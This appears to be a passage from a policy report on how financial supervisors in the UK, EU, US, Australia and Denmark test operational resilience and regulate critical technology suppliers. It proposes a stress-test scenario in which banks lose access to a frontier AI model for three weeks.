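The Bank published a toolkit with the findings to help firms trace how an incident could become a financial crisis through operational, financial and confidence effects. If the hypothetical bank's payments got stuck, other firms could not complete work that depended on them. A company waiting for its money might have to borrow to pay its suppliers. Confidence would suffer if customers saw the delays and moved their deposits elsewhere. The toolkit also lists possible remedies, the obstacles to using them, and ways to make a scenario more severe. The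 results depend heavily on the firm's own assumptions about how others would behave.

Each participant wrote a report for its board, and supervisors could also see it. Baudino notes that the Bank did not plan to check directly whether firms had made improvements. It left much of the follow-up to the industry, which later published guidance on disconnecting from a damaged system.

### One cloud scenario for two tests in 2026

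The Bank of England widened the purpose of the test before launching its current round. The objectives that its Financial Policy Committee approved in July 2025 include firms' ability to limit damage collectively, and the Bank said that future tests would cover more than payments and settlement. They could include services such as insurance claims, where losing an AI model might cause harm without interrupting payments.

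CORST26, which began in April 2026, and the SIMEX26 sector exercise in October use the same scenario, a global disruption at a cloud company. In SIMEX, about 40 of the most systemically important firms act out the incident together. CORST participants have more time and report in writing how they would respond. The previous sector exercise rehearsed an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole sector had to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24 testing the UK financial sector resilience* (2024).

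Using the same scenario twice should let the Bank compare what firms wrote with what their staff did under pressure. It has not yet published such a comparison. Firms will receive a separate report on the sector exercise. The public descriptions of CORST26 give its subject and timetable, but not how long the cloud outage lasts or whether it also cuts off AI models sold through the cloud company.

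### The ECB's test of 109 banks

The ECB's 2024 test was closer to an inspection. It covered 109 of the large euro area banks the ECB supervises directly, leaving out a few for reasons such as restructuring. In the scenario, every prevention measure had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The banks had to show that they could activate their crisis plans, notify customers and suppliers, keep operating with workarounds and restore their data. The ECB's announcement is available from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, as *ECB concludes cyber resilience stress test* (2024).

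All the banks answered a 395-item questionnaire and submitted supporting documents. The ECB also required 28 of them to run a recovery test, in which they restored critical systems from backups, and sent supervisors to check the results on site. Of the supervisory tests described here, the ECB's produced the strongest evidence, because a successful restoration is much harder to exaggerate than a written answer.

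The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. It gave each bank private feedback and used the results in its annual supervisory review. The test did not change Pillar 2 Guidance, the extra capital that the ECB advises each bank to hold. Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disciplining digital risk* that serious weaknesses could still lead to higher capital requirements later.

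The researchers also measured the test's effect on spending. Banks' cybersecurity investment rose by about 45% on average after the ECB announced the test in March 2023. This rise cannot be attributed to the test alone, because banks were also preparing for DORA and no large group of comparable banks was left out of the test. The researchers therefore compared "laggards", which had previously invested less than their characteristics predicted, with the other banks. Laggards' investment rose by 81% relative to the others, and the two groups' trends had not differed before the announcement. The increase came from laggards that faced intensive supervisory follow-up, while those that received little attention showed no significant change.

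Three of the study's six researchers work at the ECB, and higher spending does not prove that a bank would recover faster. Still, the study is good evidence that a supervisor can change banks' behaviour without capital penalties or publishing individual results, if it checks the answers. An exercise on AI providers that collected questionnaires but did not follow up with the weakest firms would probably achieve less.

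### Denmark and the United States

Denmark came closest to testing the loss of a supplier. In 2023 its financial regulator tested four banks and three data centres. In the scenario, customers first saw wrong amounts moving in and out of their accounts. Then an attack hit a third party that ran critical technology and would need about a week to restore its systems. Key banking functions were unavailable for at least seven days, and the regulator did not allow firms to assume that they could restore the systems themselves. One lesson was that the effects build up over time, so a short scenario misses some of them.

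A second Danish test in 2025 involved 11 firms, including banks, data centres and the company that keeps the country's securities records. In the scenario, an attacker had altered trading data for weeks before anyone noticed, so the backups might be wrong too. Participants did written work and had to make decisions together in live sessions. According to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026), most contingency plans assume that the rest of the sector is operating normally. Firms also struggled to run their own crisis response while contributing to the sector's. The authorities and firms have since begun writing a joint playbook for a breakdown in the securities market.

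The US securities industry association SIFMA ran an exercise called Quantum Dawn VIII in November 2025. Mondo Visione's *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VIII Exercise Tests Readiness For Polycrisis Incidents* (2026) reports that the exercise combined a Category 5 hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a market infrastructure company and a cyberattack by a state. Quantum Dawn VIII was an industry rehearsal rather than a supervisor's test, and it focused on sharing information and making decisions when staff were stretched. Combining unrelated disasters makes an exercise more demanding, but it also makes it harder to tell which one caused a service to fail.

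### What the methods can and cannot establish

| Test | Who took part | Format | Evidence | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST22 | Volunteers using or providing a retail payments scheme | Desk-based | Firms' own findings | Letter to firms and a revised payments tolerance |
| CST24 | Volunteers using or providing wholesale services | Desk-based, with workshops | Modelled effects and written responses | Letter, toolkit and FCA clarification |
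| CORST26 | Volunteers | Desk-based | Written responses | Due in summer 2027 |
| ECB 2024 | 109 banks, compulsory | Questionnaire, plus live recovery for 28 | Answers, documents and on-site checks | Aggregate summary |
| Denmark 2025 | 11 firms working with the authorities | Written and live | Questionnaires and observed decisions | Method, lessons and joint projects |

None of these tests set a pass mark. Baudino explains that operational disruption has no single measure comparable to a capital ratio, and that firms' systems differ too much for one detailed scenario to fit them all. The supervisors also wanted to learn from the tests, and a voluntary test may encourage firms to be more open about their weaknesses.

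The drawback is that supervisors rely on firms' self-assessments. Baudino warns that firms may tend to report meeting their recovery targets by default, and suggests comparing similar firms and challenging unlikely answers. The ECB's live recovery test largely avoided this problem, but none of these tests required firms to run a service with its main AI model switched off.

Another problem with using these tests for AI is that they are slow. CST22 took about 15 months from announcement to published findings, and the ECB's test took more than 16. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 after five months, so many firms would have moved to another model by the time a supervisor published findings about a particular one. Findings about staff capacity, contracts and unused fallbacks would stay useful for longer than a score for a model's work.

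### Recovery without the supplier

The completed supervisory tests all included some way to return to normal operations. In CST22, firms could obtain clean data and reconcile their records. In CST24, firms considered when to reconnect, and the ECB asked banks to restore their own backups. Even in the 2023 Danish scenario, the supplier expected a solution in about a week.

A bank could get through that week by rationing its service and extending overdrafts. The hypothetical bank's queue would reach about 56,000 payments after seven days and 152,000 after 19. If the model never returned, the bank would have to rebuild the service around a replacement instead of managing the queue, which none of these tests asked firms to do.

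The ECB's firm-by-firm approach would also miss competition for the same replacement, because in tests of that kind, Baudino writes, each firm assumes that it alone has been hit by the shock. The 2025 Danish test led to a better question. In its report, Danmarks Nationalbank asks firms that share a supplier whether they have an agreement on who gets priority, given that "the rest of the sector is likely to have the same needs".

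## What powers regulators have over firms and AI providers

Supervisors who want to test the loss of an AI provider need firms to take part and hand over data. They would learn more if the provider did too, since only the provider knows how many financial customers it has and how much spare capacity it could offer them. Supervisors generally have ample power over firms. Their power over a provider depends on whether it is designated as critical, on what its customers' contracts allow, or on older laws about bank suppliers.

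| Jurisdiction | Can it compel firms? | Can it compel an AI provider? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, under DORA and banking law | Directly if the provider is designated, otherwise through clauses in firms' contracts |
| UK | Yes, although the CORST is voluntary | Directly if the provider is designated, otherwise only for some information |
| United States | Yes, through bank examinations | Yes, for services that count as work done for a bank |
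| Australia | Yes, and the regulator can set the scenario | Through clauses in firms' contracts |

### What DORA requires of European firms

DORA (official text on EUR-Lex) requires all but the smallest financial firms to run a testing programme. Under Article 24, they must test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. Article 25 lists suitable methods, from vulnerability scans to scenario-based tests. Article 11 also requires yearly tests of continuity plans, including a switch from the main systems to the backups. Under Article 11, a supervisor could reasonably expect a bank whose payment checks depend on a frontier model to practise moving to its fallback model.

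Article 29 requires a firm to assess concentration risk before it signs a contract that supports a critical or important function. The firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on it elsewhere. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but it may still sign. The assessment covers only the firm's own contracts, so it does not measure how many other firms depend on the same AI provider.

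The duty most relevant to losing a provider is in Article 28(8), which requires firms to have an exit strategy for each ICT service behind a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the provider failing, the service getting worse and the contract ending. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of service to customers, and must test its exit plan sufficiently. Few banks could meet that standard if a model disappeared overnight. Article 30 helps by requiring contracts for these services to include a transition period in which the provider keeps working while the firm moves. But the provider can do so only while it is able, and legally allowed, to provide the service.

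Supervisors can check how well firms comply. Article 28(3) lets them demand a firm's full register of ICT contracts and any other information they need for effective supervision. The ECB also made its 2024 test compulsory for 109 banks. According to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), supervisors are pressing banks to close the remaining gaps in supplier management and continuity planning, and are checking progress through on-site inspections. A European supervisor could therefore send banks a provider-loss scenario without any new law.

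A joint exercise across the whole sector has a weaker legal basis. Article 49 lets the European authorities develop crisis exercises "involving cyber-attack scenarios", which may also test the financial sector's dependence on other sectors. To rehearse losing a provider to a government order or insolvency, they would have to stretch that wording or rely on voluntary participation.

### Reaching a provider through its customers' contracts

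European supervisors have some access even to undesignated suppliers. Where a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30(3) requires the contract to give the firm and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must also test its contingency plans and warn the firm of any development that could seriously affect the service.

The hypothetical bank buys its fraud model from Anthropic through a software vendor. If it bought directly, its supervisor could use these rights. Under EU technical standards on subcontracting, firms are supposed to extend the same rights down the chain, but this works only if the vendor counts Anthropic as a subcontractor.

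DORA also requires suppliers to cooperate in threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack a firm's live systems. Several firms that share a supplier can run such a test jointly. The law does not require suppliers to join exercises that simulate what happens when the supplier itself becomes unavailable.

### The EU's powers over critical providers

Article 31 lets the three European Supervisory Authorities designate an ICT supplier as critical for the whole EU. They must consider four criteria.

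- **Systemic impact:** how a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of the firms it serves.
- **Importance of its customers:** how many systemically important institutions rely on it, and how closely other firms are tied to them.
- **Reliance for critical or important functions:** how far firms depend on it for these, whether directly or through subcontractors.
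- **Substitutability:** whether real alternatives exist and how hard it would be to move to one.

The criterion on reliance counts banks that use Claude through a vendor. But the authorities would struggle to apply it to AI developers, because their main evidence comes from the registers, which often omit the developer behind a product. AI developers may or may not meet the criterion on substitutability, because a rival's model can do most of the same work, but switching may take far longer than a firm's tolerance for disruption allows.

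Each designated supplier gets a lead overseer, which is one of the three authorities.

| Power | Article | What it could add to a provider-loss test |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information and documents | 35(1)(a) and 37 | Numbers of financial customers, spare capacity, plans for withdrawing a model |
| Investigate, and inspect premises | 38 and 39 | A check that those plans exist and that staff know them |
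| Recommend changes | 35(1)(d) | Contract terms or technical measures that avoid a single point of failure |
| Charge a daily penalty | 35(6) to 35(8) | Pressure on a supplier that withholds information or resists inspection |
| Name a supplier that gives no adequate reason for ignoring a recommendation | 42(2) | Public pressure to prepare |

The daily penalty can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with yearly sales of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it would pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million in all. That should be enough to make most companies hand over documents. But a supplier that receives a recommendation has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't, and the penalty does not apply if it rejects the recommendation.

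If the risk remains, Article 42(6) lets the firms' own supervisors order them, as a last resort, to suspend the service or end the contract. Using this power on an AI model would cause the event that the test simulates. Supervisors must first consider the danger to firms' continuity and give firms time to carry out their exit plans, so they are unlikely to use the power on a model that many banks need. The process can also take about seven months, because the overseer has three months after an inspection to make recommendations and two 60-day periods follow.

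### Is any AI developer on the EU list?

The authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025, with 19 suppliers. CNMV reported that, before deciding, they had notified the companies they judged critical and considered their replies. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Article 31(9) requires the authorities to update the list every year. The 2025 list was a year old in November 2026, but Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) still gave it as the current one on 3 December. At a conference in Paris the day before, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but they set no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining. Article 31(11) lets a supplier apply for designation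 and gives the authorities six months to decide. Designation would bring fees and inspections, but it might also reassure banks about buying from a young company.

Google is the exception among the leading developers because it sells its Gemini models through its designated cloud business, so its overseer can ask about Gemini wherever financial firms use it as a cloud service. The authorities can reach Anthropic only indirectly, through Amazon and the other clouds that sell Claude. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that overseers could monitor companies further down the supply chain by examining how designated suppliers manage their subcontractors. Examining Amazon in this way would show how it planned to cope if Claude were withdrawn, but it would give the overseer no power over Anthropic's decision to withdraw it.

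### The July 2026 statement on frontier AI

On 31 July 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned, the three authorities published a joint statement on the risks that frontier AI poses to firms' technology. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) groups the statement's requests under prevention, detection and the management of cyber risk. The authorities asked firms to keep complete inventories of their technology, including AI components, and to assess how those components depend on each other. They also asked firms to fix vulnerabilities faster, detect intruders sooner, and strengthen their testing, backups and disaster recovery to allow for several systems failing at once.

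The statement is overwhelmingly about attackers who use AI. Its inventories and recovery tests would also help a firm that lost a model, but Goodwin's account mentions no request that firms prepare for a provider withdrawing a model or being ordered to do so. The law firm expects banks negotiating with AI companies to start asking about their business continuity and reliance on cloud companies, but the statement places no new duties on AI companies.

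### UK rules for firms

British operational resilience rules took effect in March 2022 and have applied in full since March 2025. Banks, insurers and other covered firms must identify their important business services, set an impact tolerance for each and test whether they could stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. They must also keep a written self-assessment that regulators can ask to see. Firms choose the scenarios themselves, so a bank that has never considered losing its AI provider may have a complete self-assessment that doesn't mention that risk.

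Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets regulators demand information from any authorised firm, and section 166 lets them commission an independent expert's report on the firm. The CORST is voluntary, but if an important firm declined to take part in an AI scenario, the Bank's banking and insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), could still require it to answer the same questions.

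Britain has had no equivalent of the EU's register. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require firms to report operational incidents and third-party arrangements. HSF Kramer expects these reports to help regulators decide which suppliers to recommend for designation (*HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026). The reports would also help regulators choose which firms to include in an AI exercise.

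### UK powers over critical third parties

The Treasury decides which suppliers become critical third parties, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the supplier jointly. They can gather information, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). They can also direct it to act and, in the worst case, bar it from serving financial firms.

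The rules are in PRA Policy Statement 16/24 and FCA Policy Statement 24/16, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026). A designated supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service that matters to the financial system, and regularly test whether it could stay within that level in severe but plausible scenarios. It must also rehearse its incident plan with a representative sample of its financial customers. After a serious incident, it must send the regulators and affected firms an initial report, then updates and a final report. It also needs arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way, whatever the reason.

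These duties would suit an AI developer well. Rehearsals with customers would show whether its staff could answer hundreds of banks at once. The reporting duty might also have given firms more warning in June 2026, when Anthropic posted a notice on its status page nearly three and a half hours after receiving the order. But a supplier still deciding how to comply might have had little to report, and it is debatable whether a lawful order counts as an incident before the service stops.

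The duties apply only to designated companies. Section 165A of the 2000 Act gives the PRA a narrower power to demand information relevant to financial stability from other companies that provide services to authorised firms. The PRA could in principle use this power to ask an undesignated AI developer about its financial customers, but not to make it run a test. It would also have trouble enforcing a request against a company with no British office.

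### The Treasury Committee's deadline

In January the Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026, and the Treasury has met only the cloud half of that call. Its first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July and covered units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it announced a second group of BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of these five is a specialist AI developer.

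The Treasury is very unlikely to designate an AI company as a critical third party before the 31 December deadline. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes three months in which a company can make its case, followed by up to three months for the Treasury to decide. To finish by the deadline, the Treasury would have to be well into that process already. It has also said it expects to designate only a small number of suppliers.

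The Committee seems to have relaxed its demand. When the July designations were announced, its chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed them and said "there may come a time" when the government had to consider specific AI firms, which is much milder than January's deadline. The Mills Review, an independent study of AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned, treats the issue as more urgent. It predicts that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030 and calls for regulators to coordinate more closely on shared dependencies.

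As in the EU, Google is a partial exception. The Treasury designated Google Cloud EMEA Limited, but oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and the announcement does not list them. If Google was designated for data storage, for example, Gemini would not necessarily be covered.

### The United States and Australia

American banking regulators can examine a supplier without first designating it. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can regulate and examine work that a contractor does for a bank as if the bank had done it on its own premises. The Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, statistical and similar functions. Checking payment alerts probably qualifies, but a coding assistant is a less clear case. The Act does not cover suppliers that work only for insurers, which the states supervise.

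In June 2023, the federal banking agencies issued joint guidance advising banks to plan how a third-party relationship could end, whether by moving the work to another supplier, bringing it in-house or stopping it. The guidance creates no new legal requirements, but examiners can ask a bank about its plans. A 2021 rule requires bank suppliers to tell affected banks as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, a service for four hours or more. It is unclear whether the rule would apply if a developer deliberately switched off its model to obey an order.

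American regulators thus have stronger powers over AI providers than European regulators do. But the best-known American stress tests measure capital, and the US has no regular equivalent of the CORST.

Australia has the clearest power to order the exercise. Since 1 July 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds, has applied an operational risk standard, CPS 230. Firms must set tolerances for their critical operations and run a yearly continuity exercise with severe but plausible scenarios, including disruption at important suppliers. APRA can write a scenario and require a firm to include it, so it could give every large bank the same 19-day provider loss without asking for volunteers.

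APRA gets access to suppliers through firms' contracts, much as EU supervisors do with suppliers not designated as critical. A firm's agreement with an important supplier must let APRA see relevant documents and visit the supplier. Firms had until July 2026 at the latest to bring older contracts into line. APRA's standard, CPS 230, gives it no direct authority over an AI developer, so a developer that refused these terms would lose the business but face no penalty.

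### The provider's home government

None of these powers would have kept Fable 5 running in June. The order came from the US Commerce Department, and a company that breaks American export controls can face large fines and its managers can go to prison. A European overseer can penalise a supplier for withholding documents, but not for obeying its own government. A contract that promised a transition period would have been little help either, because Anthropic could not lawfully have provided the service to foreigners.

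European law tries to make foreign suppliers easier to supervise by requiring a designated non-EU company to have an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Otherwise, financial firms must stop using it. This is meant to make penalties enforceable, according to the recital in Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022). But a subsidiary still answers to its parent, and American export rules can apply to technology abroad, so the US government could still restrict a model run in a Dublin data centre. Under Article 36, the overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the authorities there do not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers were already unsure how much power EU regulators had over foreign technology groups.

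Cooperation between regulators does not solve the problem. In January 2026 the European and UK authorities signed an agreement to coordinate their oversight of critical suppliers, but the largest AI developers answer to neither government. An agreement with the Federal Reserve would help more, but the Fed did not issue the June order and could not have lifted it. European governments could ask the US government to exempt their banks, though this would be diplomacy rather than supervision.

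Before the next order, a supervisor with power over the provider could still ask whether the provider can now check customers' nationality in real time, which Anthropic could not do reliably in June. It could also ask who would tell foreign banks, and how soon. But it cannot get an enforceable promise that the model will stay available, so the exercise has to assume that it won't.

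## Designing the scenario and running the exercise

No supervisor has publicly reported an exercise in which firms lose an AI provider. The exercises and plans that Business Quarter, Sellers and Claims Journal reported concern cloud disruption, cyberattacks or market turmoil. A supervisor would therefore need a new design, but could build nearly all of it from existing practice. The timings and limits in the version below are untested proposals.

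1. **Month 1:** The supervisor asks firms to name the model and provider behind each important business service.
2. **Month 2:** It picks the provider whose loss would affect the most services, and asks the other providers how much extra work they could take on.
3. **Months 3 and 4:** Firms write down how they would cope with a central scenario and answer short questions about two variants.
4. **Month 5:** Firms, suppliers and authorities act out the central scenario together over two days.
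5. **Month 6:** A few firms switch off their main model in one service for a set period.
6. **Months 7 and 8:** The supervisor compares what firms wrote with what happened, and publishes the general lessons.

An eight-month exercise would take just over half as long as the 2022 Cyber Stress Test, so fewer firms would have changed AI models before the findings appeared.

### Five choices that define the scenario

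The organisers first decide what firms lose, how much notice they get, how long the loss lasts, which routes to the model fail, and whether firms know when the model will return. The last choice probably affects firms' behaviour most. A bank that expects the model back in three weeks can ration its service and wait. A bank with no return date has to decide whether to start an expensive move that may prove unnecessary.

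Every firm should lose the same provider's model. If firms adapted the scenario to their own systems, as in 2022, and each chose its own main provider, some banks would fall back on providers that others had assumed were lost, and the supervisor could not combine their results. The organisers also need to tell participants the name of a real company, because firms cannot look up a fictional one in their records. Outsiders might mistake that choice for a prediction, so public documents could refer to "Provider A".

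Real events help set the scenario's severity. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a paper on the website of the Spanish research foundation Funcas, calibrates its four scenarios to events including the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Events from 2026 can serve the same purpose for two of the three variants in this exercise.

| | 12-hour outage | Three-week order | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
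| What firms lose | All of the provider's models | Its leading model | All of the provider's models |
| Cause | A fault in the provider's own computers | An order from its home government | Insolvency, with no buyer |
| Notice | None | About an hour, on a status page, at night | 48 hours |
| Routes that fail | Direct access, and software that depends on it | All | All |
| What firms know about its return | Engineers are working on it | Nothing | It will not return |
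| Basis for severity | About twice the 5.8 hours that one Claude model had errors in June 2026 | The June 2026 suspension | No precedent |

The 12-hour outage mainly tests services whose customers expect an immediate answer. It could start at eight on a Friday morning at the end of the month, when many employers pay salaries. Copies of the models at cloud companies keep running, so a firm that can also reach the models through one of those companies can show whether this backup works. The hypothetical bank, which can delay payments for up to 24 hours, should stay within that limit.

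The permanent-loss variant tests exit plans. Firms have 48 hours to copy any prompts, test cases and records they keep on the provider's systems, but they cannot take the model. The variant is useful for finding out what firms could not rebuild. Because a large provider is unlikely to vanish like this today, it is a poor basis for criticising a firm that breached its tolerance.

The three-week order should be the central scenario, because it has a precedent and leaves firms with the most decisions to make. Firms would model only this one in detail, as in the Bank's 2024 test.

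### The three-week order, hour by hour

Suppose the order covers the model behind the hypothetical bank's fraud checks. The model stops responding at 3 a.m. on a Saturday in London, about the same time Fable 5 did in June.

| Time | What participants learn | What they decide | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Saturday 3 am | Requests return errors. A status page says the provider has suspended the model | Whether to wake anyone, and whom | When and how they noticed, and which services they think it affects |
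| Hour 4, Saturday 7 am | A government order is the cause, with no end date. The provider's other models fail one request in ten | Whether to switch, to what, and who can approve it | Chosen fallback, extra capacity requested from each supplier, and expected time of the first breach |
| Day 2, Monday morning | Rival providers grant only part of the capacity that firms requested. Customers complain about delays | Which work goes first, and what to tell customers | Services outside tolerance, work done by each fallback, and critical payments missed |
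| Day 7, Saturday | US organisations regain access, but others do not | Whether to keep waiting or move permanently | Errors in a sample of the fallback's decisions, staff hours used, and security fixes delayed |
| Day 21, Saturday | The model returns with stricter safeguards, but one cloud route still fails | Whether and when to switch back | Remaining backlog, and time needed to test the returned model |

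At hour 0 the organisers reveal only what customers would see. The hypothetical bank buys its fraud software from a vendor, so it may notice only that the queue of held payments is growing. The vendor plays itself in the exercise and has to decide when to tell its customers.

By hour 4 the vendor has offered to switch to another of the provider's models, which the bank has not tested. Without a fallback, the bank will breach its limit at about 9 a.m. on Sunday. The organisers should record who makes the decision and how long it takes, because a committee that cannot meet at the weekend could use up most of the remaining 26 hours. The reported error rate matches an incident on 16 June 2026, during the real suspension, and stops firms from assuming that the provider's other models will work perfectly.

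On Monday the organisers use the figures that rival providers gave them in month 2 to decide how much capacity each firm gets. Two banks that planned to move to the same provider learn that they cannot both have what they asked for. Payment operators must decide whether to keep their systems open late so that delayed payments still settle that day, which would require other banks to keep staff at work.

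The news on day 7 follows what happened in June, when US organisations regained Mythos 5 first. An international bank might want to send London's work to New York, but an order like June's would also bar foreign staff there. The exercise would show whether the bank's lawyers know this. The organisers can also ask what a shared substitute would have to do. In July 2026 the Bank of England raised the idea of a "stand-in facility" as one possible response to severe disruption. It would provide a minimum level of service for systems critical to financial stability. After a week without the model, a bank would have a better idea of what that minimum is for fraud checks.

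The same Bank report warned that firms might come to rely on a handful of AI providers to find and fix flaws in their software. Firms' answers to the question about delayed security fixes would show how far this has happened. Adding a cyberattack to the scenario would be a mistake, because the organisers could not tell whether the attack or the loss of the model had stopped a service.

When the model returns on day 21, firms face another difficult choice, whether to switch back. A bank that has spent three weeks adapting its prompts to a rival provider's model may do better to stay with it. The organisers then end the scenario and ask firms what they would have done on the first Saturday if they had known the outage would last three weeks. The difference between the two sets of decisions is a rough measure of how much the uncertainty worsened their response.

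### Choosing the participants

In 2022 the Bank of England invited firms according to how much they contributed to the financial system's vital functions, Regulation Tomorrow reported. Systemic banks and insurers should form the core here too, but smaller firms may be added based on the map of dependence, such as a company that handles claims for several insurers. Some firms that do not use the lost provider should also take part, because customers leaving that provider may overload the ones these firms use. A group of about 50 firms is manageable, as the Bank's first system-wide market exercise had roughly that many, including pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, according to FIN.'s *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024).

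Payment and market operators see delays at many firms at once, so they can tell the organisers which problems would spread. Software vendors matter because one vendor may choose the fallback model for dozens of banks. In the ECB's 2024 test, banks had to show that they could agree a response with critical suppliers, according to The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks' strengths and gaps*. If vendors take part in the exercise, the organisers can check whether they agree with the banks' account.

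The surviving AI providers are the hardest participants to recruit, but the exercise needs them most. The hypothetical bank knows its quota at a second provider and how much more it would request, but it cannot know who else would be asking that morning. Software companies, hospitals and government departments that had lost the same model would also want the replacement. Even the bank's contracted quota may not be available, because a provider may sell larger quotas than it could supply if every customer used them in full. Only the surviving providers can see all this demand and compare it with their computing capacity.

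The supervisor should ask each surviving provider how much extra work it could accept within an hour, a day and a week, and which customers it would serve first. It should also ask cloud companies, because they run several developers' models. A cloud company might be able to run another model on the computers that ran the withdrawn one, though it would need time to set this up.

Providers may decline to take part, or may join only as observers and advisers and disclose no figures. Unregulated companies have that observer and adviser role in the Bank of England's tests. *FIFAI II*, a document from Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, reports that in a survey at a Canadian workshop in October 2025, 52% of participants chose legislation on AI service providers as a way to strengthen resilience. It also says that a simple rule to diversify is hard to apply because there are few suppliers and they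 are difficult to leave. If a provider refuses, the organisers could run the scenario with none, half and all of the requested capacity available. Firms would still learn something, but the supervisor would not know which version was closest to the truth.

### On paper, in a joint simulation and live

| Format | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk-based return | Dependence, planned fallbacks, and contracts that do not exist | Whether the plans work | Little beyond staff time and false reassurance |
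| Joint simulation | Slow decisions, and firms that count on the same supplier | How the fallback performs with real work | Tired staff, and leaks of sensitive plans |
| Live test | Real speed, errors and backlogs at one firm | Competition for capacity, unless many firms test together | Delayed payments and wrong decisions for real customers |

Written returns reach the most firms and give them time to calculate. A simulation puts people under pressure, but it runs a three-week scenario in two days, so it cannot show how tired the fraud team would be by day 7.

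A live test is the only one of the three that shows whether the service runs without its main model. Regulators already accept some risk to working systems in British security tests under the CBEST framework, which take place in live corporate environments (Regulation Tomorrow, *2024 CBEST thematic findings*, 2024). At the hypothetical bank, the fallback could first check copies of the held payments while the main model still makes the decisions, and then decide a tenth of the real cases itself. Finally, the bank would switch off the main model for 36 hours, long enough to pass the point at which staff alone would have breached the limit.

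The bank would need a rule for stopping the test, such as turning the main model back on if any payment has waited 12 hours or if a sample of the fallback's decisions contains too many mistakes. These checks would not catch every fraudulent payment in time, so the bank should decide beforehand how it would compensate customers. If a firm cannot make the test safe, it should report that to its supervisor too, because it is evidence about how well its fallback works.

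One bank's live test reveals little about the sector, because the second provider probably has room for one more customer's traffic. Several banks could switch off their models on the same day, though this might slow the second provider's service for its other customers. The US securities industry already holds joint practical tests. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Conducts Successful Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test* (2026) reported one in October, coordinated by the industry association SIFMA. A joint test for AI models could sensibly start with two or three banks and advance notice to the provider, although a provider that knows the date can prepare extra capacity.

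The formats work best together. As in the ECB's 2024 test, a supervisor could collect written returns from every firm and ask a smaller group to run a live test. Here, each firm in that group would test the same service it had described in its return.

### Unreliable and sensitive answers

Dependency maps go out of date quickly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote in October 2025 that the changing nature of AI systems is one reason third-party dependence is hard to monitor. The organisers can ask firms to update their maps a week before the simulation and to support the updates with a week's log of requests to each model. They can ask for updated maps again after the simulation and report how many entries changed. Vendors would have to supply their own logs.

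Firms may also be too optimistic about recovery times, sometimes without knowing it. Many technology leaders still cannot measure how long recovery takes, according to Curtis Simpson of Gambit Security, which has a commercial interest in the subject (cited in Friesen, 2026, *Your plan for the next system outage may be built on wishful thinking*). The supervisor should therefore treat a fallback as untested unless the firm can say when it last ran the service on it. Live tests can also check firms' estimates. If firms that expected to switch in four hours took eight, the supervisor should doubt similar estimates from firms that did not test. But firms that volunteer for live tests are probably better prepared, so estimates corrected using their results may still be too optimistic. Punishing firms for bad results would give them more reason to exaggerate their readiness, at least in the first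 round.

Firms do not want competitors to see their weaknesses, and providers do not want rivals to know their spare capacity. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Andrew Bailey noted that some information about individual firms' preparedness and use of AI tools is firm-specific. The supervisor can collect each company's figures separately and publish only totals. Totals conceal the figures of 50 banks fairly well, but if only two providers survive, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The supervisor may then be able to say only whether capacity was enough. The simulation can also leak information, because a bank that gets half the capacity it requested may guess how busy the provider is.

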